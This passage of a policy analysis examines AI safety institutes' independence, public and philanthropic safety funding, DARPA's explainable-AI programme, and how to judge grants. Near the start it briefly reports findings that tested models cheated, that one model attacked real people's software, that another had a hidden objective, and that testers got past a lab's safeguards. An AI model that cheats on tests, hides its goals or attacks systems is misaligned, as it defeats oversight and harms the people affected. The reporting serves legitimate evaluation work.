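The usual defence of this dependence is that research without access to the labs' models would be worse, and there is good evidence for this. In Anthropic's auditing game, the team without access to the weights or training data failed to find the model's hidden objective. Because AISI had Mythos 5 and could run it with the filters off, it discovered that the model would attack real people's software. Academics who depend on public releases often study models well behind the best.

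This argument strongly supports having access but gives little reason to let labs decide who gets it. The EU's law shows that a government can require access, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can give up its right to block publication. AISI could seek similar written terms and publish them.

AISI's record of unwelcome findings also counts against the charge of capture. It has reported ways around OpenAI's safeguards, Mythos 5's attack, and cheating by every model it tested for cheating. But readers can't tell from published reports how much an institute leaves out. Suppose it tests 20 models, finds serious problems in eight, and withholds its reports on four of those eight. The public would see serious problems in four of 16 reports, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. The institute would look willing to criticise labs even though it had suppressed half of its serious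 findings.

A public register of evaluations would help. The institute could list each evaluation when it begins, then record whether it published the results and, if not, why. It could also list the models that developers refused to share. Some details would have to stay secret for security reasons, but outsiders could count the unpublished evaluations and withheld models. US CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is not enough, because it doesn't show how many raised concerns.

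The best-documented limits on public testing in 2026 came from the US government. The White House asked labs to keep models from AISI, and US CAISI stopped publishing while its staff moved closer to the president's advisers. Rules against lab influence wouldn't have prevented either. For people to trust its findings, an institute also needs protection from its own government, such as a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish.

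## How large is public funding, and what has it produced?

Governments have put hundreds of millions of pounds into AI safety, but most of it pays for work other than alignment research, and much of the rest has not yet reached researchers. In the table, "announced" means a government has named a sum, "budgeted" means a ministry has set the money aside, and "awarded" means a funder has chosen who receives it.

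| Covers | Programme | Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Alignment Project, UK-led | £27m, including private money | First awards February 2026 | Awarded |
| Alignment | LawZero, Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m | From September 2026 | Announced, as a maximum |
| Alignment | AI Forge, US | $40m | Not stated | Announced |
| Alignment | National Deep Inference Fabric, US | $9m | From 2024 | Awarded |
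| Mixed | AISI's planned budget | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Budgeted |
| Mixed | AISI's October 2026 addition | £120m | Not stated | Budgeted |
| Mixed | CIFAR's safety programme, Canada | C$27m | 2024 to 2029 | Awarded to CIFAR, which had passed on about 15% by March 2026 |
| Mixed | Canadian AI Safety Institute, new money | C$50m | Not stated | Announced |
| Mixed | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Not stated | Announced |
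| Wider | AISI's Challenge Fund | £5m | From March 2025 | Announced |
| Wider | EU AI Office safety contracts | €9.08m | Bids from July 2025 | Announced |
| Wider | UK biosecurity and cyber defence | £295m | Not stated | Budgeted |
| Wider | IndiaAI's "safe and trusted AI" | ₹20.46 crore | From 2024 | Budgeted |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice, since CIFAR, for example, also pays into the Alignment Project. The budgeted sums may change.

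LawZero accounts for most of the money in the alignment rows and could receive far more than all 60 Alignment Project teams combined. The £27m for those teams averages £450,000 per project. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the 60 awards, so the success rate was slightly under 7.5%.

AISI's planned £240m over four years is equivalent to 15% of the £1.6bn that UKRI will spend on AI over the same period, though the two budgets are separate. If the extra £120m also falls within those four years, the figure rises to 22.5%. The Alignment Project's £27m is equivalent to 1.7% of UKRI's £1.6bn.

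### What philanthropists and labs spend

The largest private funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1bn in 2026. $1bn is about £750m at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, or about 12 times AISI's original budget for 2026/27. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352m, nearly ten times the value of the Alignment Project.

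These are the funder's own figures for its commitments, and they cover more than alignment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a higher 2025 figure of $409m because it combines two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

The bulletin also covers 12 other funders. Its figures add up to about $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026, but the 2026 total is much less reliable. It includes $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. It also includes $200m from the adviser Longview Philanthropy, based on a target in a job advertisement that Longview has since taken down. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had estimated Longview's giving by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on Longview's website, which would give $354m. Some money also appears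 twice, as when Coefficient funds the training organisation BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes its own grants.

Even if the true total for 2026 were half as large, it would still be far more than was spent in 2017. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9m for all AI safety spending that year.

Labs' own spending on safety is harder to estimate. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up between less than 1% and less than 5% of all staff at five large companies. It also reports that Google DeepMind's stated spending in 2024 was £1.3bn, excluding most of the computing costs for its Gemini models. If 1% to 5% of that went to safety, Google DeepMind spent between £13m and £65m on it, the upper figure being about the same as AISI's budget for 2025/26. At Anthropic, whose operating expenses were more than $12bn last year, each 1% would be more than $120m.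 But a safety team's share of spending may be very different from its share of staff, since a few researchers can use a lot of computing.

Counting publications doesn't solve the problem. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used Google's Gemini to classify the research that labs publish. Readers replied that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also noted that labs publish little of their capabilities work, which inflates safety's apparent share of their research, while Google DeepMind's many science papers reduce it.

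Headcounts depend just as much on definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which starts from a list of organisations, estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. AISI's technical staff of more than 100 would make up about a sixth of that total. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on post-training alone, so counting everyone who adjusts models' behaviour could nearly double the total.

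The labs' joint AI Safety Fund is small by comparison, at just over $10m. According to Manifund, the Frontier Model Forum had announced no new grantees in 2026 as of November and appeared to be winding the fund down.

This private money makes it harder to argue that a public grant pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Coefficient recently approved $160m (about £120m) for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, whom AISI has described as its chief scientist. The grant is about as large as the October addition to AISI's budget, and Resolution could well hire the kind of theorist the Alignment Project was designed to attract. If the chance that someone else would fund a theory project has risen from 20% to 60%, a £1m public grant now pays for £400,000 of new work on average, down from £800,000.

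Philanthropists can also move faster. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10m to help him set up an institute, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to awards. But Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals, and it says its work is limited mainly by a lack of staff. There should still be good projects for governments to fund, especially if they look for people whom a few private grantmakers are unlikely to meet.

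Some of the private money also comes from funders with a stake in the results. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so a government may be better placed to fund research that could embarrass the company.

### What DARPA's explainable AI programme produced

The Alignment Project and AI Forge are too new to evaluate. The best completed example is DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021.

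*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the program's aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Developer teams built models that were easier to explain and interfaces to present the explanations. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation and helped design the tests that the developers used to measure whether explanations improved people's understanding of the system, trust in it and performance on a task.

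Charles River Analytics, which led one XAI team with Brown University and two other partners, valued its contract at close to $8m over four years. Five such contracts would equal the $40m listed for AI Forge, so XAI was probably the more expensive programme. It also gave researchers more time. The Charles River team had about $2m a year for four years, while AI Forge's second round offers about $1.5m for one year.

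The team's main user study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), used a small custom game within StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and finally with the helper and explanations of its actions. They could choose when to use the helper, which performed better in some situations than in others, so they had good reason to learn its weaknesses. The researchers struggled to explain a very technical system in ordinary language, and this showed in the study. The order of the stages also makes any improvement hard to interpret, because people who played better at the end may have learned from the explanations or just had more practice. A comparison group that practised for as long without explanations would help separate the two effects.

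XAI tested its ideas in user studies on an unusual scale. The studies had 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised, according to DARPA's July 2021 slides on the National Academies website. By comparison, *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning for computer security, found that only 14% of papers included a user study, with a median of eight participants.

According to the slides, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. In self-driving car research at the University of California, Berkeley, people could also give the system advice as written rules, which made the car safer and increased trust significantly more than explanations did. Letting people correct a system may therefore be more useful than having it explain itself. The method is somewhat like training a language model on written principles, although a self-driving car is a very different kind of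 system.

User preference is a poor test of an explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. They used an AI assistant that taught people chess to support this argument, and they want researchers to show that people can act on an explanation.

Even better performance on a task can mislead. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who follows its advice with probability f, regardless of whether the advice is right, will be correct at this rate:

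accuracy = 0.8 × f + 0.2 × (1 − f)

If users normally follow the advice 70% of the time, they are right 62% of the time. A persuasive but empty explanation that gets them to follow it 95% of the time raises their accuracy to 77%, although it teaches them nothing about when to trust the system. On harder questions, where the system is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 46% to 41%. A useful explanation changes which answers people follow. If they accepted 95% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, their accuracy on the original questions would be 90%. A fair user study therefore has to include many cases where the system is wrong and report how often people follow its advice in those cases.

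This problem matters more for large language models, which can write a fluent defence of almost any answer. It may be one reason AI Forge asks for continuously verified explanations.

XAI's methods have probably carried over less well than its ideas about testing. Many of its teams worked on image classifiers or game-playing agents, and explaining one decision by such a system doesn't show how a language model plans an answer over thousands of tokens. XAI may have done well with the systems of its time, but it didn't give the armed forces a general solution, and five years after it ended, DARPA is again paying for research on explanations that operators can rely on.

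The clearest link between DARPA's XAI programme and current research is David Bau. The programme helped to fund his work at MIT on what individual units in image networks respond to, and he now leads the NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University. He might have gone on to language models without DARPA's money, but a funder that looked only for surviving XAI software would have missed this link.

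### Which public tools do developers use?

The best example of what AISI has produced is Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. Anthropic built Petri, its tool for automated audits of models, on Inspect, and Arb Research lists Petri among Anthropic's safety outputs for 2025. xAI's model card for Grok 4 also includes results on AgentHarm, one of AISI's tests.

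Both examples concern evaluation. They save labs work and make results easier to compare, but neither changes how a lab trains its models.

There is some evidence of collaboration on training methods. Arb also lists a paper on a new form of debate by Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen, and names Brown-Cohen among Google DeepMind's safety researchers. The paper is evidence that someone at a lab has worked on an idea central to AISI's agenda, but not that the lab trains its models by debate. AISI also draws on research from labs. It asks applicants to build on a method of training models without human labels, developed by Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic.

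The National Deep Inference Fabric now has users outside its original programme. Manifund reports that Schmidt Sciences is running its interpretability competition with the Fabric and Bau. That is a good return on a $9m grant, because entrants to a philanthropist's competition can use equipment that taxpayers have already bought.

AISI's direct effect on released products is clearest in its safeguard tests. For example, OpenAI patched GPT-5.5's protections after AISI's experts found a way around them. AISI paid its own staff for this work, so it supports in-house testing but provides little evidence about the value of grants to universities.

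It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its grantees' results. The four Canadian awards, announced in February 2026, run for a year, so their final reports shouldn't be due before 2027. A few projects could give a clear answer fairly soon. For instance, the Stanford team claims that its optimiser follows a known probability distribution. If the team trains a large network many times and the results don't fit that distribution, AISI will have learned something useful even if no lab adopts the method.

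### How to tell whether a programme worked

Publications are the easiest result to count. They show that researchers finished something and made it available, but not that it was right or that anyone needed it. Counting them also rewards teams for splitting one result into several papers. The measure is getting worse as AI systems do more of the writing. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, wrote a paper for each method they proposed.

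Replication is a better test than publication counts of whether a result is true. When AISI repeated a lie-detection study, for instance, it found a much lower success rate. But a result that replicates can still have no practical use, and a method that worked in 2025 may fail on a new kind of model. Funders also have to decide what counts as a success, since a team that shows a popular method doesn't work may save other researchers years of effort.

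Adoption by developers shows that a result is useful to somebody, but as a measure it favours tools that are convenient or improve products. A funder that relied on it might end up supporting work that labs would pay for anyway. Measuring adoption can also miss influence, since a lab may use a published training method without saying so, and researchers may drop a dangerous idea because of a paper they never cite.

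A change in a deployed model comes closest to what taxpayers are paying for. To show that the research caused it, a developer would have to train two versions of the model, with and without the new method, and test both on tasks that weren't in their training data. Labs rarely publish such comparisons for their leading models. A patch may block one attack without making the model any safer against others. And some of the most valuable research wouldn't change a deployed model at all. For example, a proof that a proposed safeguard can't work could lead a lab not to release a model that relies on it.

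A public funder would do best to set a measure of success at the time of the award, based on the kind of project. A theorist could promise a proof or a counterexample, and a toolmaker could promise users outside the project. For a new training method, the fair test would be an independent replication on a larger model.

### What to record for later

None of these measures shows whether the work would have happened without the grant. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts £2 of private research spending and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run, but these are averages across every field the government funds. Alignment may be quite different, since private donors are already expanding their funding quickly and the benefit might be avoiding an accident.

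A funder could find out much more if it kept the right records from the start.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Every applicant's scores, including the near misses | Whether funded projects achieved more than similar ones that missed out |
| What applicants planned to do without the grant, and where else they had applied | Whether someone else would have paid |
| What the labs were already working on, told to the funder in confidence | Whether the grant duplicated private research |
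| Cash, credits and computing actually used, by source | What the public spent |
| Where the researchers work two years after the grant ends | Whether the money brought people into the field for good |
| Who uses the software or method, and for what | Whether it helps with safety or mainly with capabilities |

The 41 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down could be used to estimate how much of the funded work would have happened anyway, although they are too few for a precise answer. If, for example, 12 of the 41 projects went ahead with other money, that would be 29%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 44%. If the funded projects would have had the same chance, each £1m of grants paid for between about £560,000 and £820,000 of new work. The projects AISI chose were presumably stronger and could have attracted other funders more easily, so the true amount of new work is probably lower.

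A lottery would remove that bias. AISI could fund the clearly best proposals as usual, reject the clearly worst and draw lots among those its reviewers couldn't separate. The British Academy has awarded some of its small research grants this way. The winners and losers in that middle group would differ only by chance. Comparing them would show the effect of funding only for borderline proposals, but those are the ones a larger or smaller budget would affect.

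When teams apply, the funder would also have to ask them to agree to answer questions later. A team that AISI rejected has little reason to fill in a survey two years afterwards, and the teams that did reply might well be those that had found other funding.
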